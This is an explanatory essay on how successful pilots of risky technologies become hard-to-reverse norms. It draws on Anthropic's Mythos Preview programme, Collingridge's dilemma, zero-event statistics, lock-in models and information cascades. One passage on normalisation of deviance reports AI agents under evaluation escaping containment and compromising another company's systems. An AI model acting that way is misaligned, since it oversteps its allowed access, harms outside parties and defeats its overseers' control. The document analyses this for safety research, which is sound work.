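# How a successful pilot of a risky technology becomes an industry norm that is hard to reverse

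## What does it mean for a pilot to become an irreversible norm?

Organisations often try a risky technology on a small scale before they commit to it. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic began such a trial with Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. About 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, got access so that they could find the flaws in their own systems before attackers did. In its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic promised to report publicly on the lessons within 90 days. Eight weeks in, on 2 June, it added about 150 organisations. By then partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it hoped the project would move institutions toward new "operating norms".

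There may be nothing wrong with a pilot becoming a norm. The worry is that the benefits of a pilot can show within weeks, while harms that are rare, or that affect many people slightly, may take years to appear. By then, stopping may be more disruptive than anyone is willing to accept. Whether pilots become hard to reverse in this way, and how often, is an empirical question, and answering it requires carefully defined terms.

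A *pilot* is a limited trial of a technology in real use, meant to inform a decision about wider use. This excludes trials that begin after the decision has been made. In such cases the technology would have spread anyway, so its later spread is no evidence of how much influence pilots have. In *Trying It Out*, a review of British government pilots for the Cabinet Office, Jowell (2003) wanted to reserve the word for early evaluations of a policy "still open to adjustment", but found officials using it for schemes whose design ministers had already fixed.

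A *sensitive pilot* is one whose failure could seriously harm people outside the organisation running it. For example, a bank that tries out a new way of passing on its loan losses may put other people's savings at risk, whereas trying out new payroll software mostly puts its own staff at risk.

A *norm* is a practice that a field expects of its members, so an organisation has to justify not following it, whereas during a pilot it has to justify adopting the practice. *Entrenchment* is the process by which stopping a practice becomes steadily harder, and *reversal cost* is the money, time, lost function and political effort that stopping takes. A practice can become a norm without becoming entrenched, and the reverse is also possible. A firm might easily drop an expected practice and face only some awkward questions, or it might be stuck with a system that nobody else uses. Calling a practice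 an "irreversible norm" therefore makes two claims, that the field expects it and that it is hard to stop, and each needs its own evidence.

### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, change has become slow and expensive. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts his example of the car. In 1908 its design would have been easy to change, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the problems with leaded petrol. Today the harms are well known, but changing the car means changing everything that has grown up around it. Collingridge called this interdependence entrenchment.

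*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (Liebert and Schmidt, 2010) identifies three assumptions behind the dilemma, about time, knowledge and power, and notes that Collingridge was not very specific about "early" and "late". This vagueness is a weakness because if an analyst can move the boundary between the two stages after the fact, the dilemma can fit any history.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy that closely resembles Collingridge's dilemma. AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks comes slowly, so early action may be ineffective or even harmful, and waiting may leave society exposed. In the AI version, the danger of waiting is the harm suffered in the meantime, whereas Collingridge worried about losing the power to change course.

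A small pilot seems to let people learn about a technology while it is still easy to change, and then decide whether to adopt it. This is a good argument for pilots, but it depends on two conditions. The harms must appear at the pilot's scale and before it ends, and the pilot itself must not make the technology harder to reject. Jowell's interviews give some reason to doubt the second condition. Once a government had announced a major policy, the momentum for rolling it out at once and unchanged was "sometimes impossible to resist", and officials later spent more to repair flaws they could have prevented. But Earnings Top-Up, a scheme to supplement low wages, was piloted for several years and never became national policy, because a new government preferred other measures.

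### Collingridge's remedy, and its critics

Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Collingridge took error to be unavoidable and did not expect better forecasting to help. He asked instead how to limit the harm from mistakes. He called a decision *corrigible* when people can discover a mistake in it quickly and with few resources, and when the damage is small and can soon be repaired. He saw choosing systems that are easy to control and keeping future options open as other ways of stating the same advice.

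*Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) summarises Collingridge's practical advice. He preferred many small units to a few large ones. Where nobody can tell beforehand what a remedy would cost, he preferred options with low fixed costs, so that a mistake wastes little money. He also advised monitoring a technology after it has become established. His warning signs were long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and dependence on specialised infrastructure, and he applied them to nuclear power, system-built tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He thought competition made the problem worse, because rivals concentrate on perfecting one option and stop exploring others.

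A rented AI model shows few of those warning signs for the customer, who has no plant to build and little capital to sink. By the checklist, the model should be easy to drop. If it proves hard to drop, the checklist is incomplete.

Croy's main objection is that nobody knows early on how much flexibility is worth paying for. Collingridge admitted that flexibility is expensive, and how much to pay for depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Croy adds that when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach can be more reasonable. He would accept a weaker rule, that some of the alternatives under development should always be corrigible. Liebert and Schmidt go further and suspect that Collingridge's criteria, taken seriously, could end the development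 of new technology.

These objections count against corrigibility as a general rule, but less so as a rule for pilots. Before a pilot starts, an organisation can find out what it would cost to keep the old system running for another year, or to end the contract early, without forecasting harm. It does need some guess at the harm to decide whether the exit is worth that cost, so Croy's point still applies to that decision.

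Genus and Stirling's reassessment is more favorable to Collingridge. They complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite the dilemma but neglect the rest of his work, especially his insistence on including people usually left out of such decisions, proceeding in small steps and keeping choices reversible. They also argue that small steps fit badly with problems such as climate change that seem to demand fast, sweeping action. They suggest that many small steps may add up to a large change, but the tension remains. Anthropic's case for speed in June 2026, that many other companies would probably have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, conflicts in the same way with Collingridge's advice.

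Collingridge also never worked out who counts as affected by a technology, or how those people could prevail against established interests. This omission is serious for sensitive pilots, because the people who would suffer from a failure are by definition outside the organisation that decides.

### What exactly is hard to reverse?

Someone who declares that a technology is here to stay may have any of four things in mind.

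- A contract with one supplier. Leaving means notice periods, perhaps fees, and the *switching cost*, which is whatever the customer must spend or lose to move to another supplier.
- One product. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview directly and also through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a customer could leave its cloud supplier and keep the model.
- A practice, for instance having an AI model check all code before release. A firm could replace Mythos Preview with a rival's model and carry on the practice exactly as before.
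- A capability that has spread. If every firm gave up the practice tomorrow, anyone with a good enough model could still find flaws this way. Where the model is *open-weight*, meaning that anybody can download its parameters, no one can recall it.

More parties would usually have to act to reverse the change as we move down the list. One customer can end a contract, but a whole field has to abandon a practice, and there may be nobody who can withdraw a capability. People arguing about irreversibility tend to conflate these cases. A hospital's difficulty in leaving its software supplier does not show that hospitals cannot do without the software. Similarly, the fact that a capability is widely available does not oblige any particular organisation to use it, although defenders may feel that they have little choice when attackers have it.

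Irreversibility is also nearly always a matter of degree. In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) argues that a technology is reversible if we can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its bad outcomes. A country may meet the first condition by closing every reactor but fail the second because its waste still needs containing for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Some outcomes, such as deaths, cannot be undone at any price. For most practices, though, "we cannot stop" means that stopping would take money and years, so it is useful to ask how much money, how many years and who would pay.

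Continued use is also weak evidence that a norm is irreversible. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions learn from and correct their use of AI, points out that an institution may keep a system after reviewing it and still be capable of correction, as long as it documents its reasons and the decision stays open to revision. An attempt to stop using the technology would be better evidence, because it would show how difficult stopping is.

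### When entrenchment does harm

A practice can be thoroughly entrenched and do no harm whatever. Hand-washing by surgeons is about as hard to dislodge as a practice gets.

Suppose a practice is worse than the best available alternative by an amount *d* each year, that it would otherwise run for another *T* years, and that stopping it would cause a one-time loss of *R*. Society can either accept *R* or keep the practice and lose *d* × *T* in total, so the harm from entrenchment is the smaller of the two. If the practice is no worse than the alternatives, *d* is zero or negative and the size of *R* makes no difference. But nobody knows *d* for certain at the start, so letting *R* grow is a gamble even when it turns out well.

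The size of *d* depends on whose perspective is used. In *Unlocking "lock-in" and path dependency*, a review of these ideas across eight fields of study, Goldstein, Neimark and colleagues (2023) ask whether lock-in is ever good and whose perspective determines which outcomes count as inferior. The choice of perspective also affects whether a technology is abandoned, because *d* and *R* often fall on different people. A police force that gives up a surveillance tool bears much of the reversal cost, while the people the tool misidentifies bear much of the harm, so the force may keep the tool even when *d* × *T* is far larger than *R*.

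### The claim, step by step

The full story of how a pilot becomes an irreversible norm has six steps, and evidence could count against any of them.

1. The pilot succeeds visibly and soon. If technologies spread just as well after poor results, or after trials that nobody evaluated, then success is not what drives adoption.
2. Rivals copy it before anyone knows the risks. Against this would count rivals who ran careful tests of their own first, or who had planned to adopt the technology before the pilot began.
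3. An official body endorses it, whether by a binding rule or an informal recommendation. This step does no work if adoption runs at the same pace where officials kept silent or objected.
4. Users come to depend on it. They retire the old system, lose the skills that went with it and build other things on top. Users who leave cheaply when they choose to would be evidence against.
5. Evidence of serious harm arrives late. The awkward finding would be that good warnings existed from the start and people disregarded them.
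6. Reversal by then costs more than those in charge will pay. Every case in which they did pay counts against this, and a practice that survives because it proved worth keeping does not count in its favour.

Evidence can look late in the fifth step because interested parties keep raising the standard of proof. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) notes that in disputes over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985, calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay regulation and protect industry. If this is usually why evidence looks late, longer pilots will not solve the problem.

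The claim could describe a real mechanism and still be a poor forecast for any given pilot. If each of the six steps followed from the ones before it in four cases out of five, only about a quarter of pilots (0.8 to the sixth power is 0.26) would complete all six. The order can also vary, since a regulator may endorse a practice before rivals copy it.

Three histories help test these steps. Credit derivatives, contracts by which a bank pays someone else to bear the loss if a borrower defaults, are the most direct test of official endorsement. Police use of facial recognition, software that compares faces on camera with a list of wanted people, shows whether disappointing trials stop adoption. Cloud computing, in which organisations rent computing power from a supplier's data centres instead of owning machines, tests the role of dependence. Because all three technologies spread widely, they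 can help explain how entrenchment works but not how often it happens. Estimating that would also require counting pilots that did not spread, such as Earnings Top-Up.

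## What can a successful pilot show about risk?

Benefits usually appear first because they come with ordinary use. A company that tests a tool for finding software flaws learns within days whether it finds any, and each additional company in the trial adds evidence. The people running the trial have also decided in advance which benefit to look for and how to measure it. Serious harms are usually harder to detect, and the trial is less likely to include a planned way to measure them. They are rare, so a short trial may contain none. They can take months to surface, as when an intruder goes unnoticed in a network, and they may affect people the trial doesn't monitor.

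A pilot therefore tends to end with many recorded benefits and no recorded disaster, whether or not the technology is safe. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for researchers who pool the results of medical trials, recommends that when a trial records no harm, researchers ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long. A simple calculation from the number of patients and the length of the study gives an upper limit on the risk.

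### The rule of three

Suppose serious incidents occur independently, at a constant average rate of λ per organisation per year. One organisation using the technology for a year, or two using it for six months each, adds one organisation-year of exposure. Over a pilot of *n* organisation-years, the expected number of incidents is λ*n*, and the probability of seeing none is exp(−λ*n*).

A high rate would rarely produce a clean record. The rate that would produce one only 5% of the time satisfies exp(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20)/*n*, or very nearly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper bound on the rate. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember this "rule of three" whenever somebody reports a procedure with no complications. They counted patients instead of years, and gave the rule for samples of more than 30.

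The first Mythos Preview cohort had about 50 organisations and ran for eight weeks before Anthropic enlarged it. If we assume, for illustration, that the model caused no serious incidents in that time, then over about 7.7 organisation-years (50 × 8/52) the upper bound is 3/7.7, or 0.39 serious incidents per organisation per year. That is compatible with up to 78 serious incidents a year across the 200 organisations in the enlarged programme.

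The true rate could be zero, so 78 is not a forecast, and 0.39 is only the rate at which a clean eight weeks would start to be surprisingly lucky. The same method works at other levels of confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* explains for early medical trials. For example, a clean eight weeks would have a 50% chance of happening if the rate were ln(2)/7.7, or 0.09. At that rate, 200 organisations would still expect 18 serious incidents a year.

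This is how long a trial has to run without a serious incident before it rules out a given rate at the 95% level:

| Rate to rule out, per organisation per year | Clean organisation-years needed | Time with 50 organisations | Time with 200 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 weeks | under a week |
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 7 months | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 years | 18 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 60 years | 15 years |

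A bank might reasonably want a rate of harm below 1 in 100 before it relied on such a tool. Fifty organisations would need six years (300 organisation-years) to show that, and Anthropic expected other companies to have comparable models long before then. Enlarging the trial is the quickest way to collect that much data, but it exposes more organisations to the harm and probably makes the trial harder to stop.

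Some statisticians dislike the rule. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug regulators' guidance favours it for side effects that never appeared in trials, and that it can make some of them look more common than they are. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several bounds overstates the risk further. An analyst tracking three kinds of incident might add three bounds of 0.39 and get 1.17, although a record free of all three kinds supports a bound of 0.39 on the total.

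*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* goes further and argues that analysts should use what they already know about an event, since deliberately cautious bounds can make later decisions worse. Suppose experience with similar tools were worth one incident in 100 organisation-years. Adding the pilot's 7.7 organisation-years without an incident lowers the estimated rate from 1/100 to 1/107.7, or from 1% to 0.93%. That is far more reassuring than 0.39, or 39%, but nearly all of the reassurance comes from the earlier experience. With a new kind of tool, it is doubtful that relevant experience exists.

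### When fifty organisations count as one

The derivation assumes that incidents are independent, which is hard to believe here because all fifty organisations used the same model from the same supplier. If the danger is a defect in the model or a break-in at Anthropic, the pilot amounts to eight weeks of observing one system. The exposure time drops from 7.7 years to 0.15 years, and the upper bound rises to nearly 20 such failures a year, which is too high to be of much use.

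The bound also assumes that somebody notices every incident. If organisations notice only half, the effective exposure halves and the bound doubles to 0.78. The bound further assumes that the rate stays constant over time, but an incident that takes six months to develop cannot appear in an eight-week trial, however many organisations join.

Including more organisations of the same kind would tighten the bound on ordinary, separate accidents, but some dangers would stay hidden. The clearest is *correlated failure*, in which many organisations fail at once because they depend on the same thing. Suppose 200 organisations each have a 1% chance of disaster in any year. If the disasters are independent, about two organisations fail each year. If all 200 rely on one component that has a 1% chance of failing each year, they all fail together in about one year in 100, and none fail in the other years.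 The average is two failures a year in both cases, but enlarging the trial brings evidence sooner only when the failures are independent. Failure of the shared component is a *tail risk*, a rare event with very large losses, and the trial's record would be clean almost every year despite it.

Adversaries are a further problem, because they choose what to attack. Criminals have little reason to spend months learning how to subvert a tool that only fifty well-defended organisations use. If every bank and hospital adopts it, the same work becomes worthwhile, so adoption itself can raise the incident rate. *The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) describes a similar effect without adversaries. A small preschool pilot leaves the surrounding economy as it was, whereas a national programme may exhaust the supply of good teachers and lead families to cut their own spending.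 List says there is often a threshold below which nobody responds. Attackers adapt on purpose, so there is more reason to expect a response from them than from parents.

Later adopters may also be less careful than the first ones. In surgery, for example, two large trials in the 1990s tested carotid endarterectomy, an operation on hardened arteries in the neck, and admitted only experienced hospitals and surgeons with low past death rates. The operation did well, and its use nearly doubled. Wider hospital records then showed significantly higher death rates outside the trial hospitals (Allcott 2015, *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*), and drugs might have been the better choice for some patients and hospitals. Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase have far larger security teams than most organisations. Even a flawless year at a thousand firms like them would be weak evidence of how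 a small water company would manage the same model.

### Why results tend to fall after the pilot

Allcott's own study, on electricity bills, is unusually good evidence because the same programme ran as a separate randomised trial in many places. The company Opower posted households a report comparing their energy use with their neighbours'. By February 2013 it had done so in 111 trials at 58 US utilities, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott used detailed data on 508,000 households in the first ten trials to predict the average saving in the next 101.

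The later trials reduced electricity use by 1.26% on average. His predictions were too high by 0.41 or 0.66 percentage points, depending on the method. In a national programme, that error would have been worth $560 million to $920 million in the first year. He had adjusted for differences such as house size and electric heating, but the adjustments did not improve the predictions, and one made them worse.

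Utilities in richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to sign up early, and their customers were more responsive. Utilities often began with the heaviest users, who had the most to save, and added other households later. Allcott calls the result *site selection bias* and points out that starting with the most responsive people is rational. It misleads only those who take the early sites as typical. An earlier experiment on about 300 homes in a wealthy Californian suburb had found effects three to six times larger than even the first ten Opower trials did.

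Early users of a pilot also get unusual help. *Scale up of a multi-strategic intervention to increase implementation* describes an effort by Australian researchers to help childcare services get children moving more. In ten supported services, most of the recommended practices improved by over 40%. The researchers then expanded the programme to 300 services, dropping the on-site visits to make this affordable, and eight of the eleven practices showed no significant improvement.

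List calls such losses "voltage drops" and gives other examples from preschool education. Attendance was about 85% at Perry Preschool, a small American programme, and is closer to 65% at Head Start, the national programme it inspired. Pilots may have one adult for every four children, where an ordinary budget allows one for every eight. List uses the figure of 50 to 90% for two different quantities, the share of results that lose voltage at scale and the size of the drop itself. It would be unwise to apply either to software.

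Part of the apparent loss arises because only some trials are published. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials of "nudges", small changes meant to steer behaviour, in academic journals with 126 trials covering 23 million people, including every trial by two large US government teams. Nudges raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and by 1.4 in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos estimate that selective publication, made worse by small samples, explained about 70% of the difference. Programmes also do not always fail at scale. *How effective are physical activity interventions when they are scaled-up* reviewed ten programmes that had worked in a randomised trial, and six still appeared to produce a significant improvement after expansion.

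Nearly all of this evidence is about benefits that shrank, which does not show that harms grew. Only the surgical case measured harm directly. Still, the reasons the benefits shrank (chosen sites, extra support, selective reporting) seem likely to hide harm too, since skilled and well-supported early users are also better able to avoid accidents.

### Pilots that cannot be allowed to fail

The sponsors of a pilot often want to expand the technology's use as well as learn from the trial. Ryghaug and Skjølsvold (2021) observe in *Pilot Society and the Energy Transition* that people seldom run energy pilots without explicitly aiming to scale them up. This aim need not bias the results, but it gives sponsors a reason to interpret them favorably.

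Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), in *The Multiple Purposes of Policy Piloting and Their Consequences*, studied three government health and social care programmes in England from the mid-2000s. Ettelt and Mays (2014), in *Policy piloting as policy learning*, put the programmes' budgets at £60 million, £5 million and £30 million. The 2015 study drew on interviews with 31 officials, evaluators and local managers and on more than 50 documents. It found that pilots served four purposes. One was to test whether a policy works, which is the only purpose that requires real doubt about the answer. The others were to begin the policy's roll-out, to show others how it is done, and to learn how to run it.

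The £5 million programme gave people who needed social care a budget to buy their own services. Evaluators had set up a randomised trial, but less than a year in, a new minister announced that individual budgets would become national policy. The scheme was then no longer strictly a pilot, and local staff had to prepare for the roll-out while explaining to people in the control group why they could not have a budget yet. One researcher recalled people in the room saying "I just refuse to believe it" when the evaluators presented results that were less favourable than officials had hoped.

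The £30 million programme tested the remote monitoring of patients at home in a trial with over 6,000 participants. While it was running, the health department also paid for a network to encourage other parts of the health service to invest in the same technology. *Policy experiments*, a companion paper by Ettelt, Mays and Allen (2015), reports that in 2011, before the full results came out, the prime minister, David Cameron, called the trial "a huge success" and promised a national roll-out, on which the health service expected to spend £750 million. The full results showed fewer deaths and hospital admissions among users, but the economic analysis in 2013 concluded that the monitoring was not cost-effective.

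Three programmes from one department cannot show how common such behaviour is. But officials helped to choose the cases, and Ettelt and colleagues think this favoured the more rigorous evaluations. Pilots with weaker evaluations may well look worse.

### Normalisation of deviance

In her study of the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described how organisations come to treat a clean record as strong evidence of safety, even though it is weak evidence. For years engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets, and each safe return made the erosion look more acceptable. On the night before *Challenger*'s launch, the booster manufacturer's engineers warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven astronauts.

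Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*. An organisation breaks one of its own safety norms, nothing terrible happens, and after enough repetitions the breach becomes normal. This doesn't require bad intent, and the managers sincerely believed that the *Challenger* launch was safe. But the 24 safe shuttle flights before it proved little, since by the rule of three they are compatible with a loss rate of about one in eight. The damaged seals were better evidence than the safe landings, and they suggested that the shuttle was unsafe.

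Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to the companies that build advanced AI. They look for four mechanisms, which they illustrate with *Challenger*, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like delay, until those who urge caution have to prove that there is a danger. Barkett and colleagues see this in the race between AI companies and between the United States and China.
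- Prior success gives false assurance. Each model that a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because large organisations divide up their work. Safety researchers may find a problem and have no say over the release.
- Independent oversight erodes. Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf, and AI companies largely write, run and enforce their own safety policies.

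The second mechanism matters most for pilots. Enough months without an incident can shift the burden of proof onto whoever wants to stop the pilot, and so turn it into a norm, even if those months provided very little information about the risk.

Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they acknowledge that the cases show how the mechanisms operate and "not how often they end in failure". To learn how often they do, researchers would have to study organisations that faced the same pressures without a disaster. If production pressure is just as common among those organisations, then finding it at an AI company doesn't help predict whether the company is heading for trouble. The paper cites a review of 33 studies that found normalisation in every industry examined, from oil and gas to healthcare. Barkett and colleagues read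 this as a sign that the problem is general, but it also suggests that the mechanisms are too common to predict disaster by themselves.

The evidence about AI companies is ambiguous too. Barkett and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and compromised another company's systems. The incident shows that containment can fail, but it would be a case of normalisation only if OpenAI came to treat such escapes as routine. Barkett and colleagues concede that their observations also fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions, and they propose a test. Revisions to a company's safety policies should follow new safety findings if the company is learning, but should loosen the rules and follow competitors' moves if it is drifting. Nobody has yet applied this test systematically, so their account of AI companies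 remains a plausible hypothesis.

### Is a flawed pilot still better than none?

Still, a flawed pilot is usually better evidence than the alternative. Allcott checked whether comparing a site's energy use before and after the reports went out would work better than extrapolating from trials at other sites. Extrapolating gave smaller errors, despite the bias in those trials.

Pilots are also good at catching frequent harms. A technology that caused one serious incident per organisation per year would have a 99.95% chance of causing at least one in the 7.7 organisation-years of the Mythos example. Eight weeks is therefore enough to reject a technology that harmful, provided that somebody notices the incident and acts on it. An early success is weaker evidence than an early failure can be, because it leaves most of the uncertainty about risk unresolved.

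A loose upper bound on the incident rate is not in itself a reason to refuse a technology, because the old way of working also has risks. A company that doesn't look for flaws in its software, for example, leaves them for attackers to find. If a typical incident would be cheap to repair, a company might sensibly accept even 0.39 incidents a year for a large benefit. The bound becomes a serious obstacle in a sensitive pilot, where incidents would harm outsiders, because the tolerable rate is then far below anything a short trial can demonstrate.

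Whether the pilot helps also depends on what the organisation would have done without it. If the organisation was going to adopt the technology anyway, it can only gain from a chance to catch the more common failures first. But it may be worse off if it would otherwise have waited for better evidence and instead treats eight uneventful weeks as reason enough to adopt.

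## Why do rivals copy a pilot before its risks are known?

An organisation that has run a pilot has its own results, but its rivals may know only who took part and a few headline figures, and still adopt the technology without a trial of their own. Economists and sociologists have proposed four main reasons. The technology may become more useful as more organisations adopt it. Rivals may think earlier adopters know something they don't. Managers may mind failing alone much more than failing along with everyone else. Or a field may come to regard adoption as what competent organisations do. The reason matters because bad news about the technology would stop copying that has some of these causes but barely affect copying that has others.

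### When every adopter makes a technology more useful

Many technologies improve with use, because suppliers learn from faults and trained staff become easier to find. Others become more valuable as more people adopt them. *Path Dependence*, an article on economic history, gives the example of track gauge, which is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines use it. Economists call both effects *increasing returns* to adoption.

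Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, modeled how increasing returns affect competition between two technologies, A and B. He published the best-known version in 1989. In the model, adopters arrive one at a time, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each makes a permanent choice on arrival and benefits more if many earlier adopters chose the same technology.

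Take somebody who prefers B. Let *a* and *b* be the values this person puts on A and B when nobody has adopted either, and let *s* be the gain from each earlier adopter. After n_A people have chosen A and n_B have chosen B, A is worth *a* + *s*n_A and B is worth *b* + *s*n_B. The person will choose A, despite preferring B, once

n_A − n_B > (*b* − *a*)/*s*

Suppose the preference gap *b* − *a* is 6 and each earlier adopter adds 2 to a technology's value. Someone who prefers B is indifferent when A leads by three adopters and chooses A when it leads by four. People who preferred A all along choose it too, so from then on every new adopter extends A's lead and B never recovers, which Arthur calls lock-in.

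Until one technology is four adopters ahead, each new adopter is equally likely to choose either one. If both groups' preferences are equally strong, each technology has an even chance of winning, and the market settles after 16 adopters on average. If a pilot gives A its first two adopters, A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 75%, whatever people learned from the pilot about A's risks. A pilot that gave A its first four adopters would guarantee that A won.

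The winner need not be the better technology. Suppose everyone agrees that A starts out worth 10 and gains 1 with each adopter, while B starts at 8 and gains 3. The first adopter picks A, and so does everyone afterwards. The eleventh adopter gets 20 from A, but would have got 38 from B if the first ten had chosen it. Arthur points out that a small subsidy cannot help the losing technology catch up in such a market, because the gap is already too wide, while a large one may drive out the winner.

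The model assumes that nobody can wait for more evidence, and that no company owns either technology or cuts its price to win customers. But AI companies own their models, so a company with a better one could pay customers to switch. Some technologies also have diminishing returns. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out, and Arthur expects such technologies to share a market. An AI model that finds software flaws could have increasing or diminishing returns. Its supplier may improve it by learning from users, but wide use also gives attackers more reason to study it.

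### When earlier adopters seem to know something

Other people's choices are evidence about whether a technology works, even if the technology gains nothing from being popular. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that reasonably treating these choices as evidence can lead to an *information cascade*, a run of decisions in which people copy earlier choices and disregard their own evidence.

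Suppose organisations decide one after another whether to adopt a technology that is equally likely to be good or bad. Each runs a private test that gives the right answer 70% of the time. Each can see what earlier organisations decided, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an organisation tosses a coin.

Say the technology is in fact good. The first organisation does what its test suggests. The second does the same if its own test agrees with the first organisation's decision, and otherwise tosses the coin. After two decisions:

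- Both have adopted with probability 0.595. Either both tests were favourable (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), or only the first was and the coin favoured adoption (0.7 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.105).
- Both have rejected with probability 0.195, by the same reasoning (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5).
- They have disagreed with probability 0.21, and the third organisation is back where the first one started.

If the first two organisations adopt, the third adopts even when its own test is unfavourable, because two adoptions outweigh one test. Others can't infer its test result from its decision, so the fourth organisation is in the same position as the third, as is every organisation after it. If the first two reject, a cascade of rejections starts in the same way. After ten decisions, fewer than one sequence in 2,000 is still without a cascade, and about 25% of sequences (0.195 out of 0.79) end in a cascade towards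 the wrong decision.

An organisation that relied only on its own test would be wrong 30% of the time, and an industry of thousands whose members copy each other does barely better. If 50 organisations pooled their test results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than 1% of the time. The industry's tests provide enough evidence to judge the technology, but most of the results stay hidden when organisations copy each other.

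Cascades are also easy to break. In this example, two adoptions make the odds about 3 to 1 that the technology is good (0.595 to 0.195). A thousand more adoptions leave the odds at 3 to 1, because the later adopters are only copying. If somebody then publishes one unfavourable trial, no more reliable than a single organisation's private test, the odds fall to about 1.3 to 1. An organisation whose own test was also unfavourable will then reject the technology, so decisions depend on private evidence again.

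The same trial would hardly matter in Arthur's market. If A leads by 1,000 adopters and each adds 2 to its value, its popularity alone gives it an advantage of 2,000, and the bad news would have to outweigh nearly all of that. Unlike a cascade, dependence gets stronger with every adopter. But a cascade can turn into dependence if organisations that adopted a technology only because others had then retrain their staff and build other systems around it. Evidence that would have broken the cascade in the first month may then arrive too late to change anything.

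In the same model, running a pilot with very capable participants may have a drawback. If the first organisation's test is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second organisation defers to it, and so does everyone after that, so the whole industry relies on a single test. Bikhchandani and colleagues show that later adopters would be better off if the first test were slightly less accurate than theirs, because the second organisation would then use its own. A pilot that includes Apple and Microsoft provides good evidence about the technology, but it may discourage other firms from running their own tests.

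Repeated public reporting makes an industry more likely to reach the correct cascade. With tests that are right 75% of the time, the chance that it has done so by the thousandth decision is 81% without public results, 86% with an average of one public result per 1,000 decisions, and 98% with ten. But a single weak result published before anyone has decided can do harm, because it may sway the first few adopters and make their choices less informative. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that early reports about the benefits of oat bran set off a fad in this way. A pilot whose results are published only once, after 90 days, is closer to the oat bran case than one whose results are published repeatedly.

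### Do people really ignore their own evidence?

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory in 1997. They chose one of two urns with different mixtures of balls. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from the chosen urn, heard the earlier guesses, and then guessed aloud which urn it was. Cascades formed in most of the rounds where the theory predicted them.

Later experiments gave it less support. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained participants' choices much better than rational updating did. Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005), in *Informational Cascades in the Laboratory*, ran an expanded version with 227 people and concluded that fewer than 10% could make the necessary deductions.

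*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) provides the broadest evidence, combining 13 such experiments. When players would have done best to follow others against their own evidence, they earned on average 53% of the possible payoff, only slightly more than by choosing at random. The figure depends on how one estimates the payoffs. If they are calculated from the true odds of each game, players learn from one another much more successfully, though still less well than perfectly rational players would.

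People in laboratory experiments seem to copy too little, which counts against cascades as the main explanation for an industry's rapid adoption of a technology. But they got their private evidence free and knew how reliable it was. A company has to pay for its own evaluation of an AI model, and may decide not to do one. A company that copies without evaluating isn't strictly in a cascade, since it has no evidence of its own to disregard, but the next company learns just as little from its decision.

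Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a possible case from New Mexico, where in 1945 a village with 84 corn growers began to try a hybrid seed that yielded three times as much as the old one. By 1947, 60% of the growers had adopted it. Two years later only 3% still used it, because the villagers had decided that the corn tasted worse. The higher yield was obvious at the first harvest, but the taste took longer to affect the growers' choices. The case doesn't prove that the growers were copying each other, since each of them could see the yield and taste the corn. But it shows that rapid adoption can be easy to undo when people can go back to what they used before.

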